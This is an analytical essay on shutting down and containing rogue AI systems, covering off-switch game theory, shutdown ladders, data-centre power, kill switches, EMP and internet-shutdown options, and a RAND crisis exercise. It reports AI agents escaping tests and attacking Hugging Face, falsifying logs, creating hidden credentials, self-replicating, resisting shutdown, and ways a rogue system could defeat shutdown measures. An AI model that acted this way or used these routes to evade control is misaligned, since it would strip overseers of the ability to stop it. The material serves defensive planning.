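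The amount of evidence needed should depend on what a missed copy could do. For a weak agent that people can quickly contain again, a thorough search and a few weeks of monitoring might be sufficient. For a system that nearly took over critical infrastructure, even a 1% chance of a surviving copy could be too high. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing the networks and computers, or leaving them disconnected indefinitely, would give nearly complete confidence. He doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had already come close to an existential catastrophe. The temptation to reconnect would be strong, because the costs of containment would keep rising and a surviving system would probably stay quiet.

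## Shutting a system down

Even a contained system may keep running until someone stops its machines. Whether people can do that depends partly on whether the system would accept being switched off and partly on whether they have the means to switch it off. An agent that resists may still be easy to stop, and one that would never resist may run for days if the people who could stop it do not know where it is.

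### Why a system might leave its off switch alone

A system can try to avoid being switched off without having a survival instinct. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has turned it off, so the task gives it a reason to stay on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

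In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene. It can tell the human what it plans and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know whether the action would help or harm her.

Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

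A human who is wrong 20% of the time allows 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than the alternatives. Waiting stops being the best option as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
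|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs, the robot does better by acting at once when it is more than about 89% sure that the action is good. If it is certain, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8, because the imperfect judge would stop one good action in five. The robot then has a reason to disable its off switch, even though its only goal is to help her.

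Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a human always decides correctly whether to switch a robot off, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because it learns which from her decision before acting. This holds only if her decision depends on whether the action is good. If a coin toss decided whether the robot was switched off, and the action had an expected value of −2, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

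People would not always want a machine to obey its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard. The car has quite good information about what it should do and the child is a very poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off button.

The game is less reassuring about misaligned systems, because its robot already has the right goal and is unsure only about how to serve it. A system that had learned to maximise a company's revenue would have no particular reason to take an operator's objection as evidence that it was wrong, and might treat the operator as an obstacle.

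The human must also know something that the robot does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by restating the game so that nature first picks the action's value, which only the human knows. But someone overseeing an AI system that designs chips may understand the consequences of its plan less well than the system does. The robot also has less reason to defer as it grows more certain of what the human wants, so a system that defers at first might stop as it learns.

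The result is therefore useful as a design aim, but it does not show that existing systems would accept shutdown. Gruetzemacher notes that recent research has found AI systems that resist shutdown.

### The shutdown problem

Another approach keeps whatever goal a system has and adds something that makes it accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. Nate Soares and colleagues called this the shutdown problem in 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's team could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

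An obvious method is to reward the system for being switched off. Suppose it expects to earn 10 points by finishing its work. If shutdown earns it 9, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. If shutdown earns it 11, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its operators. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch. A small error in the estimate would give it a reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, and the right amount would change as the work went on.

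The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved theorems suggesting that the difficulty is fairly general. Under seemingly innocent conditions, an agent that pursues goals competently will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, even if it has to give something up to do so. The theorems apply to agents with consistent preferences, and today's models may not fit that description well. The theorems are still a good reason not to assume that a more capable system would accept shutdown by default.

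### Six rungs

To stop a system that resists, people need control over something it depends on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, examines whether US authorities could stop such a system by cutting off electricity. The report ranks this last of six measures because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Who would act | Why it might fail |
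|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or a cloud company | The system has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer does not control |
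| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force companies to cut the network links | Network carriers, internet exchanges and operators of shared data centres | Many private companies have to act, one missed link can defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the supply from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

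Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a medium-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong (rung 1). It also creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access (rung 2). The original developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware (rung 3).

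The data centre's operator could then turn off the right machines in minutes. But it would be cutting off a paying customer at the request of outsiders, even though the customer's own records look normal, so a cautious operator might well want a court order first.

The ladder is less safe than its number of rungs suggests, because one cause can defeat several rungs. If each of the first five had a 30% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only about 0.2% of the time, but a shared cause would make this more likely. Colgan and colleagues name four ways the rungs before the last could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned credentials and monitoring against its operators, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could try to bring about all four by deceiving,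 persuading or threatening the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. Officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles if civilisation were threatened, but they could not do so in the moderate case. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could then cut the power quickly within the law. If private companies refused to act, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts, and cutting power from the grid would be a weak fallback at best.

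Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the agent is hard because it could operate from sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where developers train their models. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

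Their analysis assumes that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. If it can do so before people detect it and issue an order, shutting it down probably will not work. In Palisade Research's experiment, each copy took about 54 minutes to set up the next, and few court orders would arrive that quickly.

### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports three such events in the area around the Virginia utility Dominion. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power on 10 July 2024, and data centres using a similar amount did so on 17 February 2025. In the largest such event PJM has experienced, on 22 July 2026, data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched.

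The first of these events is the best documented. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces it in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) to a failed lightning arrestor on a transmission line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds.

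Data centres protect their computers against voltage drops with batteries that take over instantly and are meant to last only until the grid recovers or a backup generator starts. Many of the Virginia data centres also had equipment that counted the drops and, after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone manually reconnected it to the grid. At the third drop, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

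In 2026, a mechanical failure on another line caused the first group of the data centres to disconnect from the grid. This raised the grid's voltage, and a second group disconnected in response.

In these events, the data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid, as NERC found for 2024. No utility cut them off, so the events do not quite test a shutdown order. But the equipment would presumably respond to a deliberate cut in much the same way, by starting the backup supply automatically, and a rogue system could keep running for as long as the generators had fuel. To finish the shutdown, someone would have to stop the generators or block fuel deliveries. Anyone with enough access to stop the generators could probably switch off the servers too, so cutting the grid supply adds rather little.

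A deliberate cut could also disturb other electricity users. When a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the grid's voltage and frequency rise, which can damage equipment. In July 2026, PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems. Operators who knew about a cut beforehand could reduce generation to match, although NERC warns that uncontrolled reconnection of large loads could also cause problems.

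US regulators are working on a different problem, the reliability of the grid. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres and similar users. The grid operator PJM wants data centres to stop disconnecting over minor faults. That change would make the grid more stable but would not make any data centre easier to shut down.

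### Finding the machines

From the fourth rung onwards, responders need to know which building the system is running in. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore put tracking first on their list of emergency measures. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

Investigators might trace a system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Software that recognises AI-written text, or hidden marks in such text, might also help. A system that has reached only a few data centres could be easy to find. Barnett and colleagues accept that finding every copy could be effectively impossible if many are running on personal computers.

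Their next measure is to slow the system's spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance hiring websites could check that each customer is a real, identified person. Security testers could look for weaknesses before a rogue system exploited them, and governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with it. Identity checks would stop an agent from opening an account under an invented name, but they would not have stopped the agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, which used the account of a real, verified company.

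Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward, technically, to stop a system confined to data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread across ordinary computers, and the measures they suggest investigating for that case are far more destructive. They also list fail-safe equipment for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, to limit cascading failures that AI systems might cause.

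Much of this depends on records that governments would have to start keeping well before an emergency. In a preliminary assessment of the technology for each measure, Barnett and colleagues found no technical barrier to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres, or placing controls such as chip kill switches in them. They judged chips that securely report their own location to be much further off, with no working prototype. Governments could therefore begin a basic register of where the chips are with shipping records and inspections. Barnett and colleagues argue for starting soon, because the task becomes harder as more chips enter use.

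### What developers have switched off

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its leading models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer at once. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The directive cited national security authorities and required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

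Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, notes that this included US citizens, whom the order did not target. The company presumably had no quick and reliable way to check every user's nationality. An emergency order can therefore have much wider effects than its wording suggests if the developer cannot block only the users it targets.

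The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. After reviewing a demonstration, the company said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company agreed governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not think this order met that standard.

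The Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) describes the effects on users. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new ones ran on the customer's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. Other companies' software that sent requests to Fable 5 stopped getting answers, and Anthropic advised the developers of that software to switch to another model. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the pause had also affected British customers and had raised the issue of technological sovereignty.

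The suspension is good evidence that a developer can quickly stop selling access to a model that runs on servers it controls, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a rogue system. The concern was that people would misuse the model, and nothing suggests that the model resisted. Withdrawing a model from customers also leaves its weights in place, and the developer may still be running copies internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's internal tests, so cutting off customers' access would not have stopped them.

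OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026, which is closer to what an internal failure would require. But pausing training does not shut down models that are already running. In July, after OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers, it took nine more days to find and shut down the last copy from the same family of models.

OpenAI is developing an automatic stop for unanswered alerts, which could have saved hours on 19 July. But that day the agents took over the machine that hosted their test environment, and they could have tampered with an automatic stop running on it. The stop would need to run on separate equipment, with credentials the agents could not obtain, and it should cut off the test if it loses contact with the monitoring system.

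### When the switch itself becomes a target

*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu, calls for a kill switch after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. One objection is that anyone who gained control of the switch could use it as a weapon. A hostile state might disable the AI systems that a rival's banks depend on, and a rogue AI might switch off the systems that defenders were using against it. Colgan and colleagues add that a rogue system could compromise the computers that carry a shutdown order, causing the switch to fail when people needed it.

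A switch with one keyholder is unusable if that person can't be reached, and anyone who steals the key can use it. Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 5% chance of having their key stolen, independently of the others. If three people hold keys and any two keys operate the switch, the chance that too few keyholders can be reached falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance that an attacker gets enough keys falls from 5% to about 0.7%. Requiring all three keys would make it even harder for an attacker to get enough of them, but at least one keyholder would be unreachable about 27% of the time.

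These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is again the weak point. If all three people keep their keys on the same company's phones, one flaw could expose every key. A persuasive system could also give all three the same false story. The keyholders would need different equipment and sources of information, which would probably slow them down.

The danger also depends on how much one command can switch off. A physical switch inside a data centre affects only that site, and an attacker would have to enter the building to use it. A remote command that could disable every AI chip of a certain type would be far more useful against a system running in many places, but it would also be extremely valuable to steal. For most incidents, many local switches and a well-rehearsed way of reaching their operators are probably safer. However, they would be slower, and some escapes might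 leave no time for hundreds of phone calls.

### The harm to people who rely on the model

Switching off a widely used model would also harm innocent people. A hospital might use it to triage emergency patients, and a small firm might have built its only product on it. Fear of causing such harm, and of being sued for it, could make a developer hesitate when it should shut the model down.

The June suspension is weak evidence of how bad this would be. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and most could use another model instead. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted government cyber defenders and research partners. The order took a defensive tool away from them, but that tool was also only a few days old.

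Replacing one model with another works only if the replacement does not share the problem. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, and Fable had extra safeguards. If a hidden flaw in an underlying model led to a loss of control, operators might have to shut down every product built on it at once. Customers would then need a model with a different origin, or a way to work without AI.

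Exempting hospitals from a shutdown order makes sense when the concern is misuse by other customers, since a hospital's copy can keep working while the developer blocks everyone else. An exemption is much more dangerous if the model itself is misaligned, because the exempt copies may be as misaligned as the rest and would have access to hospital networks. In that case, it would be safer to move hospitals to a substitute prepared in advance.

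A shutdown is still justified when the alternative is worse, but the harm it causes depends partly on preparations made beforehand. If a hospital can return to paper records within an hour, officials can order a shutdown on weaker evidence than they would need if patients would start dying without the system.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall weights it has published. Barnett and colleagues write that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. Whoever runs a copy can also remove any shutdown mechanism in the accompanying software.

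A developer can lose the ability to shut down a model even if it never publishes the weights. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the developer could not stop the agent because it had licensed the model to run on hardware it did not control. A licence could require the customer's system to check in regularly with the developer and stop if it received no answer. That would protect against an accident or a careless customer, but an agent that can falsify its logs might get around it.

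Physical measures still work to some extent after release. Authorities could search for a very large model in the few places able to run it. Such a search would not help with small models, the best of which will presumably become more capable.

Barnett and colleagues mention two precautions. Governments could limit the release of models with high-risk abilities, and they see no technological hurdle to doing this. Researchers could also develop models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked file would be of little use elsewhere, but as of 2025 there was no working prototype. Until there is one, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its ability to shut the model down, so it has to judge before the release whether anyone will ever need to.

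## Last-resort measures against an AI system spread across the world

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an off switch works when people can recognise the danger in time, confine it to components they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. People can't confine a system with copies in dozens of countries this way, and any measure broad enough to reach every copy may well create a greater hazard. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer says of this situation, "We have only bad options left to us." His RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines three such measures: nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or crowd it out.

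Vermeer's paper assumes that a rogue AI has spread across the world or is likely to, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the survival of the US government. He considers only technical measures that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He has in mind an AI that can affect the physical world and survive without human maintenance.

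Experts disagree about how realistic the first assumption is. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the computer scientist John Thickstun replies that this would take an enormous amount of computing power, that the chips are scarce, and that an AI system would need human help to get many more of them. Scarce chips are a good reason to doubt a takeover of the whole internet, but a few hundred copies in enough countries would satisfy Vermeer's assumption, and small models need much less hardware.

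### An electromagnetic pulse

One last-resort measure against a rogue AI would be to explode a nuclear warhead high above the atmosphere to try to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. People on the ground feel no blast, shock or radiation, according to FERC, the US energy regulator. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime, and the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii.

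The pulse has three parts. E1 is very fast and does the most damage to electronics, E2 resembles lightning, and E3 is slower and can damage the power grid. Vermeer concentrates on E1 and takes most of his figures from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010). The E1 field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long and could destroy the small components attached to it. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb does not make the field much stronger.

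A warhead must generally explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the strongest fields on the ground. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. The field exceeds three quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong fields would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long the atmosphere takes to recover.

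Even then, the pulse might not destroy the right machines. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Large data centres, probably the main targets, may be among the better shielded buildings. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help against E1. Vermeer thinks only a real pulse could show how much damage it would do.

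Specialists also disagree about the effect on the power grid. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that damage to important substation equipment was unlikely to cause long, nationwide blackouts. In a study of E3 alone, EPRI found that voltage might collapse across several states or more, but none of its scenarios brought down the whole US grid. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF, 2019) objected that EPRI had not placed its simulated explosions where they would produce the strongest fields, and that it had wrongly implied that only megaton weapons could have serious effects.

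The pulse is an unattractive option on either view. Much of the rogue system's electricity supply might survive if EPRI is right, and if its critics are right, hospitals and waterworks could lose power for a long time while data centres with working backup generators kept running.

Vermeer adds that the pulse would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight it. A system that could restore itself from backups, or that controlled shielded robots, might recover first, and people would have lost the computers, telephones and power lines they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers would also have to hold their fire. Without a convincing explanation beforehand, American warheads exploding over their territory would look like the start of a nuclear war.

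A pulse would also rarely be the best choice. If responders know which buildings the system is in, a few detonations might be enough, but cutting power to those buildings would do far less harm. If they do not know, they may need hundreds of detonations. One case where a pulse might be the best choice is a known group of sites that the system defends so well that nobody can get near them. Gruetzemacher mentions a pulse only as a possible way to bring about Class 2, the widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure at the top of his ladder.

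### Shutting down the internet

People might shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep existing copies from coordinating, though this would not destroy the AI. But the internet consists of separately run networks, with many routes between most places. In the CBS News report, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that it "was built to survive the loss of any part of it" and that there is no central switch. He is explaining why an AI system could not easily take over the internet, but the same design would make it just as hard for people to turn it off.

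Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. One is to attack the border gateway protocol, which networks use to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers, the Tier 1 providers, withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks. An attacker could also exploit the cryptographic certificates that some networks use to check routes, but too few networks had adopted them for this to work widely.

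Another target is the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the system politically easier to shut down than the carriers' routes, although the operators maintain nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world. Many other computers also keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The greater weakness of this measure is that a program can store the numerical addresses and work without the names, which exist for people's convenience. A shutdown could therefore cut off the responders while barely affecting the AI.

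The remaining option is to disconnect the internet physically. Networks connect to each other at more than 1,000 internet exchange points, and undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic. Disconnecting all the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and require nearly every country's agreement. Satellites and the private links between large companies would still carry traffic. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in time to matter unless its builders first redesigned it for the purpose.

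### What a partial shutdown might achieve

A few sites carry a disproportionate share of internet traffic. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of it passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, argues that a partial shutdown could still be disruptive, though he thinks the AI would probably keep spreading.

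Slowing network connections would hinder the spread of a large model much more than it would hinder coordination between copies that already exist. If the model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A model one hundredth the size would still cross the slower connection in a little over two hours. A short message telling other copies when to attack would arrive almost at once at either speed.

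Slowing the copying could still end the spread if each copy made fewer than one successor on average. The table uses invented figures to show what a partial shutdown might do.

| Situation | Days to make each copy | Days before responders remove a copy | Successors per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal internet | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Shutdown slows only the AI | 25 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Shutdown also slows the responders | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |

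In the second row the population eventually dies out, and in the third it keeps growing, though more slowly. During an internet shutdown, responders would need radios, private networks or agreed instructions that worked offline. Vermeer likewise notes that people would have to coordinate eradication offline. The shutdown would also cut connections for finance, traffic control, emergency services and parts of the military, so it could not last long unless society had prepared for it.

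Gruetzemacher's reply therefore seems right about disruption, but disruption helps only if responders use the time it gives them to find and remove copies. The case for a partial shutdown is strongest when the system is a large model, most of its copies are in one region, and that region can be isolated.

### AI tools against a rogue AI

Companies already use AI to watch AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. But these tools work on a company's own systems, so they do not have to break into anything. Tools for stopping a rogue AI that had spread across the world would have to reach every system it was running on, including those owned by others.

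One of two hypothetical tools Vermeer describes is "digital vermin", software that would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The vermin would need to break into machines and modify themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it first, and because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. The vermin would also take computing power from other users of the infected machines, possibly including hospitals.

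A "hunter/killer AI" would instead find the rogue system on each machine and delete it. It would have to break into computers, defeat an adversary that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer doubts that the last two are compatible. If the hunter had to wait for human approval before entering each machine, the rogue AI could move on. If it could spread, adapt and resist removal without approval, it would have most of the abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous, and a flaw in its goals could produce a second loss of control. Developers would also be building it soon after their methods had failed to control another system. If both came from the same underlying model, they might share a flaw.

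The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because governments could give it entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to rely on hacked machines. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits that keep the hunter under control. That seems plausible against a swarm of mediocre agents, but much less so against a system that already runs in large data centres of its own. Nate Soares told Vox that he was even more sceptical than Vermeer about using AI to control AI. Vox compares the idea to bringing cane toads to Australia in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads had little effect on the beetles, killed many other species and still live in Australia.

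Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, because they do not immediately cut off anything the rogue system depends on. This is probably the better role for them, since a tool that searched one isolated network at a time, especially for dormant copies, could work more slowly and under closer supervision. People could install it, so it would not need permission to spread by itself.

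### Whether the measures could work together

Vermeer suggests layering the three measures. For example, responders might first release AI tools to hunt the rogue AI, then shut down parts of the internet to limit its spread, and keep the electromagnetic pulse in case everything else failed. A combination would probably constrain the rogue AI more than any single measure, but the measures interfere with one another. Tools that travel over the internet cannot reach machines that responders have disconnected. If responders delay the shutdown until the tools finish, the rogue AI can keep spreading, and a pulse might destroy the data centres on which the tools depend. Planners would have to decide beforehand in what order to use the measures and which networks to keep open for the tools.

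The first of Vermeer's three conclusions is that existing technical tools are unlikely to be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, although AI tools look somewhat more promising than the others. His reasons are convincing for the AI he describes, which can find new routes and do without domain names. They are weaker for a large population of less capable agents, some of which might stop working as soon as their usual connections failed.

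His second conclusion is that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. This follows partly from his choice of options, because he considered only what one country might do alone and at short notice. Carriers in many countries could withdraw their routes together if they had agreed to, and nuclear powers could at least have a way to explain the purpose of a launch. However, no agreement would help an electromagnetic pulse penetrate concrete or stop a program from storing addresses.

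The third conclusion is that the world must avoid this situation altogether. That is sensible, but Vermeer does not compare the value of different ways of avoiding it. One way is to stop an escaped system while it still runs in only one or two data centres, so his findings are a strong argument for spending on rapid detection and local containment. He considers an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction improbable, but thinks a loss of control is likely enough to justify preparing.

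### Local action, threats and bargaining

Vermeer's paper leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, though he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. Many countries taking local measures at once could have a global effect, and he expects such coordinated responses to do less collateral damage than one country acting alone. He also leaves out missile strikes and high-powered microwave weapons because, after a brief look, he thought they would be hard to use on a global scale.

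The paper also excludes attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) casts doubt on deterrence, because sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even force may have little effect on a system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, arguing that a system considering a takeover would be less likely to attempt one if it expected people to carry out drastic containment measures and survive them. That could work only on a system that plans ahead and has something to lose, and only if the threat is credible. A threat to set off 150 nuclear warheads is not very credible, since carrying it out could cripple the country that made it. A system that already controls the resources it needs also has little reason to accept a bargain or keep its side of one.

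*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that developers train AI systems on public discussions of how to counter them. A future system may therefore know about every measure described here. That would help deterrence, which requires the other side to know about the threat, but it would weaken any measure that depends on surprise. For instance, a system that expected an attack on the domain name system could save a list of addresses.

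## Who has the authority to act in an AI emergency

A plan to cut off a data centre or part of the internet is useful only if somebody has the authority to order it and knows when to do so. In 2025 RAND put groups of officials and analysts through a simulated crisis called Robot Insurgency, partly to learn what such people would need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise.

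### An attack with no known attacker

In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a security crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

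The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that would call for moves to forestall China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A wrong guess about the attacker could be disastrous, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Some players in every run wanted the government to invest in faster ways of tracing an AI attack to its source.

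A week may be optimistic. After the break-in at Hugging Face began in July 2026, it took nine days to establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible, even though both companies were investigating and neither was hiding anything from the other. Attribution came up again in November, when outages and attacks affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. The Trump administration insisted that the incidents were not linked (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

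Because it takes time to establish who is behind an attack, the players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could sensibly authorise these measures first, since it would not have to reverse them when it learned more.

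Two groups of players discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought the threat in the second turn could justify a form of civil defence in which people might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Both groups wanted a plan for communicating with the public.

All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, and all doubted that the government could do it. They had no detailed list of which infrastructure to unplug first and did not know what harm unplugging it would do. Many of the robots might be imports, so officials would need help from foreign manufacturers. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information, and on private companies for much of the expertise needed to analyse a rogue model. One group pointed out that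 the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to arrange any of this.

The plans the players found missing included rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in software and a way to keep developing AI defences while under attack. They also wanted options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis.

Four short sessions cannot predict what a real council would do, and the scenario made attribution important by withholding the attacker's identity. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people find they lack. Giving an official the power to order a shutdown would not have solved the players' main problems, because they did not know what to shut down or whom to call.

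### The AI Kill Switch Act

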